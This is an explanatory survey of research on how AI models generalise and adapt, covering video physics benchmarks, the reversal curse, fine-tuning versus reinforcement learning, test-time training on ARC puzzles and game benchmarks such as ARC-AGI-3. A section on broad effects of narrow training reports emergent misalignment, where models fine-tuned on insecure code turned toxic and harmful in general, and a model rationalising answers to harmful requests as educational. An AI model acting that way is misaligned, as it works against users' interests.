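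Wiedemer and colleagues argue that any score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because another prompt might work better. On their symmetry task, scores for the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns. Failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But if a model has learned a general rule for mirroring a pattern, the wording of the prompt shouldn't matter so much.

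Smooth video can also hide poor reasoning. On *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), Kling 1.6, a video model from 2024, scored 77.0 percent for visual quality and 1.6 percent for reaching the right result.

Wiedemer and colleagues compare a video's frames to the steps in a chain of thought. The comparison is weaker for models that remove noise from all frames together, as those of Kang and colleagues did, because no frame is finished before the next one begins. *ViDecide* (2026) tested whether this difference matters. Two video models that developers had tuned for reasoning solved only 11.3 and 7.7 percent of its multi-step tasks. Models trained to generate one frame after another did better than all the alternatives, and reached 77.9 percent on FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots without crossing lines. These models were trained on the tasks, so their success was not zero-shot, but it suggests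 that the way a model generates video contributes to the failures on long tasks.

### Physical plausibility in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, video models still failed to predict even the basic path of a dropped object in most of the videos in *PISA Experiments* (2025). *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) scored later models by generating questions about each prompt and checking each video against them.

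| Model | Objects | Actions | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Veo 3 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The models usually showed the right objects but were less reliable at showing what happened to them. The physics scores are also the least trustworthy, since they correlated with human ratings at only 0.48, compared with 0.68 for actions.

*Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse when several physical laws applied in succession, for example when an object's speed after a fall determined what happened in a collision. Kang and colleagues' small models had joined two familiar events correctly, so the difficulty may lie in carrying the exact speed and position from one event to the next. The models tested in *Apple-π* also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same.

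The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models capture regularities that usually accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. These results fit that conclusion, but plausibility tests are poor evidence about generalisation. Falling objects are common in ordinary video, so a model that gets them wrong has failed inside its training distribution. Success can be just as hard to interpret because, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple may fall in a generated video because the prompt said it would. Kang and colleagues avoided both problems by giving their models only opening frames and choosing speeds they knew were missing from the training data.

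## Adapting a trained model to a new task

In-context learning, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can all help a model adapt to an unfamiliar task. A fourth method, test-time training, briefly trains the model on the few examples that come with a single test question and then discards the changes.

| Method | Source of new information | Weights | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
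| In-context learning | Examples or facts in the prompt | Unchanged | While they stay in the prompt |
| Fine-tuning | Texts or answers supplied by someone else | Changed | Until further training |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own attempts | Changed | Until further training |
| Test-time training | The examples in one test question | Changed | For that question |

The choice matters because the same information can have very different effects in the prompt and in the weights.

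### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model answered 96.7 percent of questions correctly when they gave the description and asked for the name, the same order as in training, but only 0.1 percent when they gave the name and asked for the description.

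The next-token loss helps to explain this. A sentence of the form "A is B" trains the model to predict B after A, but not A after B. The model could have learned from pretraining that facts often occur in both orders, but it did not apply this pattern to the new facts. Adding other facts in both orders to the fine-tuning data didn't help. For facts trained with the name first, Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability of the name given the description. The correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the model was not simply failing to put a stored fact into words.

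"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar asymmetry with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid identifying private individuals.

The reversal curse depends on the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on one reversal test for GLM, which is trained to fill in gaps in text, and 0 percent for Llama, which is trained to predict the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact. Performance on reversed questions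 improved greatly.

Models are much better at reversing a fact when it is in the prompt than when they learned it through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities or put all the sentences in the prompt. The model chose the right name for a reversed description nearly every time when the sentences were in the prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning.

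Guessing among the four names would have been right 25 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse because it had learned to always favour the names it had been trained to write after a description, whatever the question.

The difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning was smaller when the facts supported one another. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with invented ones. Fine-tuning alone then had some success on reversals. Related facts may have helped the model infer the answer. For example, "eagles have wings" might help a model that has learned "birds include eagles" to conclude that eagles are birds. In-context learning was still better overall, but it hardly helped when the articles stated only one fact about a category.

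In one study using facts about an invented world, researchers had a language model work out the consequences of the training texts before fine-tuning. They put training texts in the prompt, asked for rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that combined several texts, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt, and in many cases better. The additions contained no new facts about the invented world, but they stated explicitly what the original texts only implied, so fine-tuning trained the model on those implications directly.

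The study tested only one model, and the invented words may have made some tasks artificially hard. Longer prompts also made the model less accurate, so the prompts for the largest datasets included only an eighth of the documents.

### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on correct answers, with reinforcement learning (RL). One task was a card game in which the model had to make 24 from the values of four cards. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new values. For example, a jack, an 8, a 3 and a 2 make 24 as 10 + 8 + 3 × 2 under the training rule and as 11 + 8 + 3 + 2 under the test rule.

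The other task was to navigate a city. The model trained on compass directions and then had to give directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The table shows accuracy under the changed rules. For navigation, accuracy is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task under the changed rule | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
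| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, though only slightly in the card game. Most of the difference between the two methods arose because fine-tuning made the model worse. Chu and colleagues also needed some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning so that the model's answers would follow the required format.

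Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and traced the damage to the training prompts. These always gave the face cards the same value, so a model could ignore the stated value and still get every answer right. To check, the researchers stated a new rule but marked the answers by the old one. In most cases, the fine-tuned models scored about as well as they had in training, so they could still play the game but were ignoring the new rule.

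The models did much better on unseen card values after training on several different ones. Varied prompts did not prepare them for harder problems, such as hands of five cards, but fine-tuning on chains of thought helped with those. Fine-tuning with both varied prompts and chains of thought matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, Lin and colleagues took the chains of thought from a model that had already been trained on the task with reinforcement learning. Their result shows that fine-tuning can pass on a general solution that reinforcement learning helped to find.

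Fine-tuning can appear to generalise worse than it does if it stops too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long chains of thought. Performance on programming, science and instruction-following first fell, then recovered and passed its starting level. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 44.1 percent before fine-tuning. With the same number of weight updates, it scored 46.8 percent when trained on each example once and 63.3 percent when trained on each one eight times. Weaker models benefited less, and training on badly written solutions made performance worse.

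The amount of data also matters. Reinforcement learning typically uses several attempts at each problem, while a fine-tuning set often has one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning did not reach this level with one correct solution per problem, but it did with as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000. Some of those attempts had wrong final answers but may still have contained useful steps. The larger set also covered more of the rarer solution methods.

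The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is too strong as a statement about the two methods. Much of the difference between them disappears when the fine-tuning data are as varied and plentiful as the attempts that reinforcement learning generates. In the experiments of Lin, Hou and their colleagues, fine-tuning on the best data mixture worked better than reinforcement learning, but 90 percent of that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

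### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces at least occasionally. It might therefore make existing abilities more reliable without adding any. To test this, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

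A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has about a 90 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, so a tester could easily conclude that it can't solve the problem. With 256 attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92 percent.

Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at one and slightly worse at the other.

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
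|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did far better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts and were far ahead at 256. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percent ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

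Some successes could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest school mathematics problems that the models solved. The original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one correct chain. Results were similar on programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods they tested make models more efficient at reaching solutions they could already produce, but often reduce the range of problems the models can solve. Distillation, or fine-tuning on a stronger model's chains of thought, did extend that range, presumably because the stronger model supplies solutions that the weaker one might never have produced.

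Despite their result, reinforcement learning still matters in practice, because a user who asks once gains a great deal if the success rate rises from 1 to 90 percent. Pass@k also can't distinguish an absent ability from one the model shows very rarely. Suppose a problem requires five steps, and the model gets each right 10 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so its pass@256 is about 0.26 percent. If training makes each step reliable, the model will seem to have gained a new ability, although it could already do each step some of the time.

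Yuan, Chen and colleagues found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations it already knows. Their tasks use 24 simple operations on strings of letters, which can be nested inside one another, according to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026).

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with this. Its problems were chains of calculations in which each result fed into the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts if the model had first been fine-tuned on data that included some two-part chains. It brought no improvement if the fine-tuning data contained no chains, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

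The two results may be compatible if learning depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. In a common method of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from their scores. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts has a 7.7 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that succeeds on one in 100,000 has a 0.008 percent chance.

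*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives evidence for this explanation. On chains of four string operations, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3 percent accuracy. After fine-tuning on combinations, the model reached about 40 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50 percent, with half as much training as when it was used alone.

Whether a model can combine skills also depends on the subject. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual mathematics skills above 69 percent, but the models mostly failed problems that required two of them together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had more success combining skills in programs that simulate bouncing objects. Its explanation is that code can often be combined by joining finished parts, while a mathematics problem may need a new line of reasoning to connect the skills. In both studies,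 the trained models solved almost none of the problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

Reinforcement learning may add more to a model's abilities when the model can use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a model that could look up information over several rounds. The trained model's advantage over the original grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. Training had mainly improved how the model used the information it retrieved.

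Together, these experiments support a qualified version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Reinforcement learning can produce combinations that the original model practically never achieved, provided some attempts succeed during training. The experiments give little evidence that it produces wholly new strategies. But they used fairly small open models, and Yue and colleagues did not settle whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond its original range.

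### Training on the test puzzle

Test-time training became prominent through ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows three to five pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to colour in every enclosed area, or to complete a symmetrical pattern. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to produce an output that must match exactly. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, which may require several dependent steps or change with the context.

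A language model can attempt these puzzles by in-context learning, with the grids written as text. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, also trained the model on each puzzle's own examples. For a puzzle with three example pairs, they hid each pair's output in turn and trained the model to predict it from the other two pairs, which gave three exercises. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, or 24 in total, and swapping colours or reordering the examples gives more. They trained a small set of extra weights on these exercises, used them to solve the puzzle, and trained a new set for the next puzzle.

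Accuracy on 80 puzzles rose from 5 to 29 percent for a model with one billion weights. A model with eight billion weights reached 53.0 percent on the full public validation set, and 61.9 percent, about the average human score, when combined with a system that searches for programs. Without rotations and the other transformations, the smaller model solved 55 percent fewer puzzles. Much of the gain therefore depended on the researchers knowing in advance that these changes preserve the kind of rule. They had also fine-tuned the models on artificial puzzles beforehand.

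The method helped less on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult language tasks, where it raised accuracy from 50.5 to 57.8 percent without such transformations.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's ARC competition, predicted that test-time training would become the main way for language models to handle tasks outside their pretraining. Test-time training remained important in the competitions, which limit computing power, but reasoning models have since reached much higher scores by working through the examples in the prompt. The table gives results from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to February 2026.

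| Date of result | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 competition | MindsAI | 55.5% | – |
| 2025 competition | NVARC | – | 24.0% |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | 84.6% |

For comparison, online workers solved an average of 77 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Individual test-takers averaged 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2, although panels of people could solve every puzzle. By early 2026, the best models scored higher than the average person on both, so the earlier claim that language models cannot solve such puzzles no longer holds. The groups did not all work on the same puzzles, so small differences mean little. Gemini 3 Deep Think's attempts cost $7.17 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and $13.62 on ARC-AGI-2.

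The scores are less informative about adaptation to a new kind of task. Gemini 3 had probably trained on many puzzles in this format, as its knowledge of the colour code suggests, and the 2025 competition winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24 percent. CompressARC, a small system with only 76,000 weights, is an exception. According to Vahdati and colleagues, it solved 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by training on individual puzzles instead of large-scale pretraining.

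### Broad effects of narrow training

Test-time training discards its changes to the model after each question, but the changes from ordinary fine-tuning persist and can affect much more than the intended task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

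Comparison models fine-tuned on secure code did not show this effect, so further training on programming alone did not cause it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code did not show it either when the prompts presented the code as educational, so the purpose of the code apparently mattered as well as the code itself.

One possible explanation is that the training examples fit both a narrow rule, writing insecure code when asked for code, and a broad one, acting against the user's interests in general. The model could learn either, because the data contain no conversations on other subjects that would favour the narrow rule. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

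Narrow training can have broad benefits as well. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on chains of thought from Countdown, a game of making a target number from given numbers. The model's accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.0 percent on the graduate-level science questions and from 37.5 to 43.8 percent on programming problems. The researchers attribute this to habits of reasoning such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. But the model became slightly worse at following instructions, and fine-tuning on mathematics with long chains of thought made it more likely to answer harmful requests. It sometimes justified doing so in its reasoning, for example by saying that the answer was for educational purposes.

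Training a model on narrow data can also change its behaviour on other tasks, because the same weights process every prompt. These changes may be harmful or useful, and a test on the training task will not detect them.

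## People and models learning the same unfamiliar games

In most of the adaptation experiments so far, the model learned from examples or scores it was given. In a game with hidden rules, players have to work out what the controls do and how to win by trying things and seeing what happens. If the game is truly new, a model can't have learned the solution in training, so a win is good evidence that it adapted.

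These games also allow a fairer comparison between people and models than an exam in law or chemistry, where the score depends heavily on earlier study. Both start without knowing the rules, and researchers can count how many actions each needs. The comparison is still imperfect because people have years of experience with objects and space, and they see a picture while a model may receive a long list of numbers.

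### One game, level by level

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consists of 135 games, of which 25 are public. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. The game waits for the player, so fast reactions don't help. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only a basic grasp of objects, shapes and simple physics.

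In LS20, one of the public games, the player has to carry a symbol to a goal. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the game's seven levels. On level 2, the player must rotate the symbol before delivering it, with limited energy. Yellow stations refill the energy, but each disappears after one use. On level 3, the player has to discover how to change the symbol's colour. By level 5, the marker that rotates the symbol moves, so the player has to meet it at the right moment and still have enough energy to reach the goal.

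The first level of each game is an easy introduction. Someone choosing actions at random would win the first level of LS20 about once in 355 attempts. Later levels require players to combine what they have learned, so luck helps little.

### Counting actions against a human baseline

The score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions this takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model uses a, the level score is:

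$$s = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. (This follows the written description in *ARC-AGI-3*. The formula printed there applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132 percent.) Later levels count for more. If the model completes the first k of L levels, its score for the game is:

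$$E = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{1 + 2 + \dots + L},\ \frac{1s_1 + 2s_2 + \dots + ks_k}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}\right)$$

Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each, and a model completes the first three in 20, 25 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 100, 64 and 25 percent. The game score is (1 + 1.28 + 0.75)/15, or 20.2 percent, although the model completed 60 percent of the levels. Perfect play on those three levels would give a score of only 6/15, or 40 percent. The final RHAE is the average over all games.

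People score 100 percent by definition, but the average person would score less because the baseline for each level comes only from people who finished it. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept the game if at least two of them completed every level. To set the baseline for a level, the foundation ranks the finishers by the number of actions they used and takes the middle one, which is the third-best when there are four or five.

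The baseline can also be too lenient. Participants received a fixed fee and $5 for each game they solved, with no reward for using few actions, although some restarted levels to improve. A model's thinking and tool calls also don't count as actions, so it can consider thousands of moves before making one. RHAE therefore measures how efficiently a player uses actions in the game, which is sensible if real experiments are expensive, but it ignores the amount of computation.

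### Six months of scores

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 percent according to the April revision of the paper. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives official results that Zeng and colleagues collected. All are for the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps unpublished and uses to test models over the internet.

| Model | Released | End of training data | RHAE |
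|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | December 2025 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | January 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | May 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | April 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider-adapter harness | September 2026 | April 2026 | 99.9% |

The two results for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model run in different setups. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, while the standard harness is the same for every developer. Context management matters because each grid has 4,096 cells, so a full record of earlier turns soon becomes too long for the model to read. The 62.7 percent from the standard harness is the better figure for comparing models,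 while the 99.9 percent from the adapter is better evidence of what Astra can do with a good record of its own moves.

Both models that scored above 30 percent have training data that extend past March 2026, when the public games appeared, so the data could include those games, or discussions and recordings of them. Memorised solutions wouldn't help on the private games, which the foundation designed to have mostly different mechanics. Familiarity with the format might help, though, and a developer could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. The foundation considers this a form of overfitting and tries to discount it. But it's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a model is better at adapting to new games or was better prepared for games of this kind.

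### Finding the rules and applying them

Games that appeared after a model's training cutoff are a better check. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presented 70 new text games in August 2026, after the training cutoffs of both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The state of each game is a short string of characters, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Many games have a creative mode, in which the player can experiment without using up the steps allowed for the level.

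In one public game, the player enters strings made of the letters a, b, c and d and learns only whether each is acceptable. On one level, the rule is that a string must contain more a's than b's, so "a", "ac" and "baa" are acceptable but "ba" and "abba" are not. A player who has tried only "a" and "ba" might think that a string must start and end with a, but trying "ac" would refute this. After testing strings, the player has to classify eight new ones and loses a life for each mistake.

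Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, while GPT-5.5 won about a quarter. In later tests by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 18 of the 21 public games at its highest reasoning effort, in a basic harness without tools. These results make it unlikely that the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came only from preparation for that benchmark, but they don't rule out broader preparation. Battleday and colleagues speculate that developers now train models on so many game-like environments that a new short game often lies between ones the model has practised. On this view, the models interpolate between games, as the regression transformers with enough training tasks did between sets of coefficients.

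At least one person won each of the 70 games at the first attempt. This total combines the best performances of many people, so it is comparable to the 57 games that at least one model won, rather than the 50 that Claude Opus 5 won. The players were also far from typical. Battleday and colleagues recruited them through academics and puzzle-solving communities, and encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper. Some played a single game for more than an hour. No overall human win rate is available, so we can't tell whether an average person would do better or worse than Claude Opus 5.

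To find out what made the games hard, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and goal, without any strategy. It won 69 games, compared with 18 when it had to discover the rules itself. This is strong evidence that Gemini's main weakness was finding the rules, since the model and the games were otherwise the same. Gemini also almost stopped using the creative mode, presumably because it had little left to find out.

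Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.4 percent on the private ARC-AGI-3 games, perhaps partly because of their visual format. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings, and Gemini completed every level, taking a median of 24 steps per level compared with 23 for people. The rewritten games were only approximate copies, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

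The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees that perception is the obstacle. It argues that Claude Opus 4.6 must have been able to read the grid in the game where it did well only with a handcrafted harness. Both findings could be right, because difficulty reading the grid may cause a model to fail when it also has to work out the rules, but not when its harness already contains a suitable strategy.

A low score in an ordinary video game is harder to interpret. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted a hundred games made for people. Battleday and colleagues object that many of these games explain their rules and also require visual perception and long-term planning, so a failure has several possible causes.

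### A theory of the game written as a program

If finding the rules is the difficult part, a harness can help by organising the search for them. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write its theory of the game as a program. The program takes the current state and an action and predicts what the player will see next. The model's weights do not change.

On level 3 of LS20, the model's program predicted that the carried symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. Schema ran the program on all 139 moves made so far, and it predicted 138 correctly. The model then added a rule for the colour change, and the program predicted all 139 correctly. Next, the model used the program as a simulator, and a search through 795 different states found a 15-move plan that should win the level. Schema carries out such plans one move at a time, and if the game differs from the prediction, it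 cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the model.

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own models. These harnesses already let a model keep notes and run programs. The table gives RHAE on the 25 public games.

| Model | Developer's coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
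| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

Without tools, the same models scored between 1.2 and 20.2 percent. In Schema, Claude Fable 5 completed all 25 games using 57 percent as many actions as the human baseline. The training data of all three models end before March 2026 and so could not include most of these games, although the foundation had released three of them as a preview in July 2025.

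Zeng and colleagues then removed one part of Schema at a time. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and the ten games with the longest human baselines.

| Version of Schema | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

Their examples show how each part can help. On level 2 of LS20, the model assumed that it could reuse an energy station. The first of its 43 planned moves contradicted this, but without the check during a plan, it made the other 42 and ran out of energy. On level 5, it had a correct program but, without the search, worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions instead of 65. In another game, a model that couldn't check its program against past moves fixed one rule and broke others, and the share of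 past moves it could explain fell from 97.7 to 65.2 percent.

The sizes of these drops are less certain. In the main experiment, the complete version of Schema with the same model averaged 84.8 percent on these ten games, based on the published score for each game. That is 12 points higher than in the comparison above. The limit of 2,000 actions per game doesn't obviously explain the gap, because every level the model completed in the main experiment fell within it. If scores vary this much from run to run, some of the differences between versions could be due to chance.

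The 99.2 percent also shouldn't be compared directly with the official scores, because the public games are easier than the private ones and harness builders can study the public games first. Without a special harness, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation also released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. But the comparison between Schema and the coding harnesses is sound, because both used the same models on the same games.

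Results on other games suggest that Schema is useful beyond one benchmark. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 19.3 at medium reasoning effort with Schema and 8.7 without it. At maximum effort, the averages were 20.3 with Schema and 18.0 without it. Another harness, Prime Agent, had scored 95.5 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5, but Battleday and colleagues found that it brought no improvement on the 20 hardest games of DiG-bench.

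Zeng and colleagues also used MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms containing 100 gems. GPT-6 Astra collected 33 gems in Schema, compared with 23 in OpenAI's coding harness. Part of this difference came from playing longer, since after the same number of actions the totals were 30 and 23. A rule about sliding on ice that the model had learned near the start still worked in a different room almost 25,000 actions later. The model's 33 gems in Schema exceeded the median of 29 for the 50 best people on the public leaderboard, but were far below the 80 that each of the top three collected.

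### The best player and the typical player

The choice of human player matters even more in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well people and models improve over repeated attempts. Its 20 text games have rules that contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work does not. Each player had five attempts at most games and ten at the hardest. A score of 100 means matching the game's reference score, which for most games is the best possible.

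| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peak scores than any model. This lead is small, and the selection method favours the people. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and the researchers picked the highest scorer in each, so the result for the best people combines scores from up to 20 different students. Each model's figure is an average of three runs. Choosing the best of 25 runs for each game would raise the models' peak scores too.

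The average student did worse than all but one of the models and methods tested. Lack of effort may be part of the reason. In a game about predicting the output of a machine, one of the two best players ran 40 tests in the first attempt and none in the last. The records don't show whether players stopped testing because they were bored or because they thought they understood the machine. So although the bottom row is a fair estimate of how paid students performed, it may underestimate their ability.

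In half of the games, the characters or objects changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. This distinguishes learning a rule from memorising a successful move. In one game, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes never change. GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five attempts, although the king had rejected some of those dishes. Claude Opus 5 compared the accepted and rejected dishes, worked out which properties the king wanted, and repeatedly scored 100 on new menus.

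Li and colleagues compared how quickly models learned when a game repeated exactly and when its details changed. In exact repeats, Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt and Claude Opus 5 by 4.10. When the details changed, Sonnet improved by 2.23 points and Opus by 3.51. Sonnet's learning in repeated games therefore depended more than Opus's on details that didn't carry over.

How a model records its experience also matters. In a game about combining gems, a method that summarises each attempt turned one failed combination into a rule against many combinations the model had never tried. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record of past attempts worked better than all the summarising methods, but two of those methods reached higher peaks than the full record with Claude Opus 5. Schema removes the need to choose, because it keeps every past move and tests the current theory against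 all of them.

### How people and models explore

Scores don't show how a player learned a game. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They analysed 144 completed games by 64 people and compared them with public records of models playing, including 119 completed games in Schema and two similar harnesses.

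People often worked with vague theories. In one game, a player described an enemy as following her path and planned to lead it on a detour, without knowing how far behind it would stay. A model playing the same game recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five exact positions and worked out that a round trip took eight moves. Descriptions that left out such details appeared in 50.0 percent of the human games and 14.3 percent of the models' games. The harnesses explain part of this difference, since a program that has to predict every cell of the next grid must include exact details.

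When seeking information, people also explored something unfamiliar without a particular hypothesis more often than the models did (40.6 percent of actions, compared with 10.7 percent). Both groups tested a specific hypothesis in about 49 percent of these actions. The gap in open exploration is uncertain because another 35.5 percent of the models' information-seeking actions combined several purposes.

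People and models both relied on what they already knew. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the *Mario* games and dropped the idea when it didn't work. Models compared one game to peg solitaire and another to the puzzle Lights Out. Such analogies occurred in 25.7 percent of human games and 21.8 percent of the models' games. The analogies help players learn quickly, but they also show that these games are less new than their hidden rules suggest, even though the designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing games.

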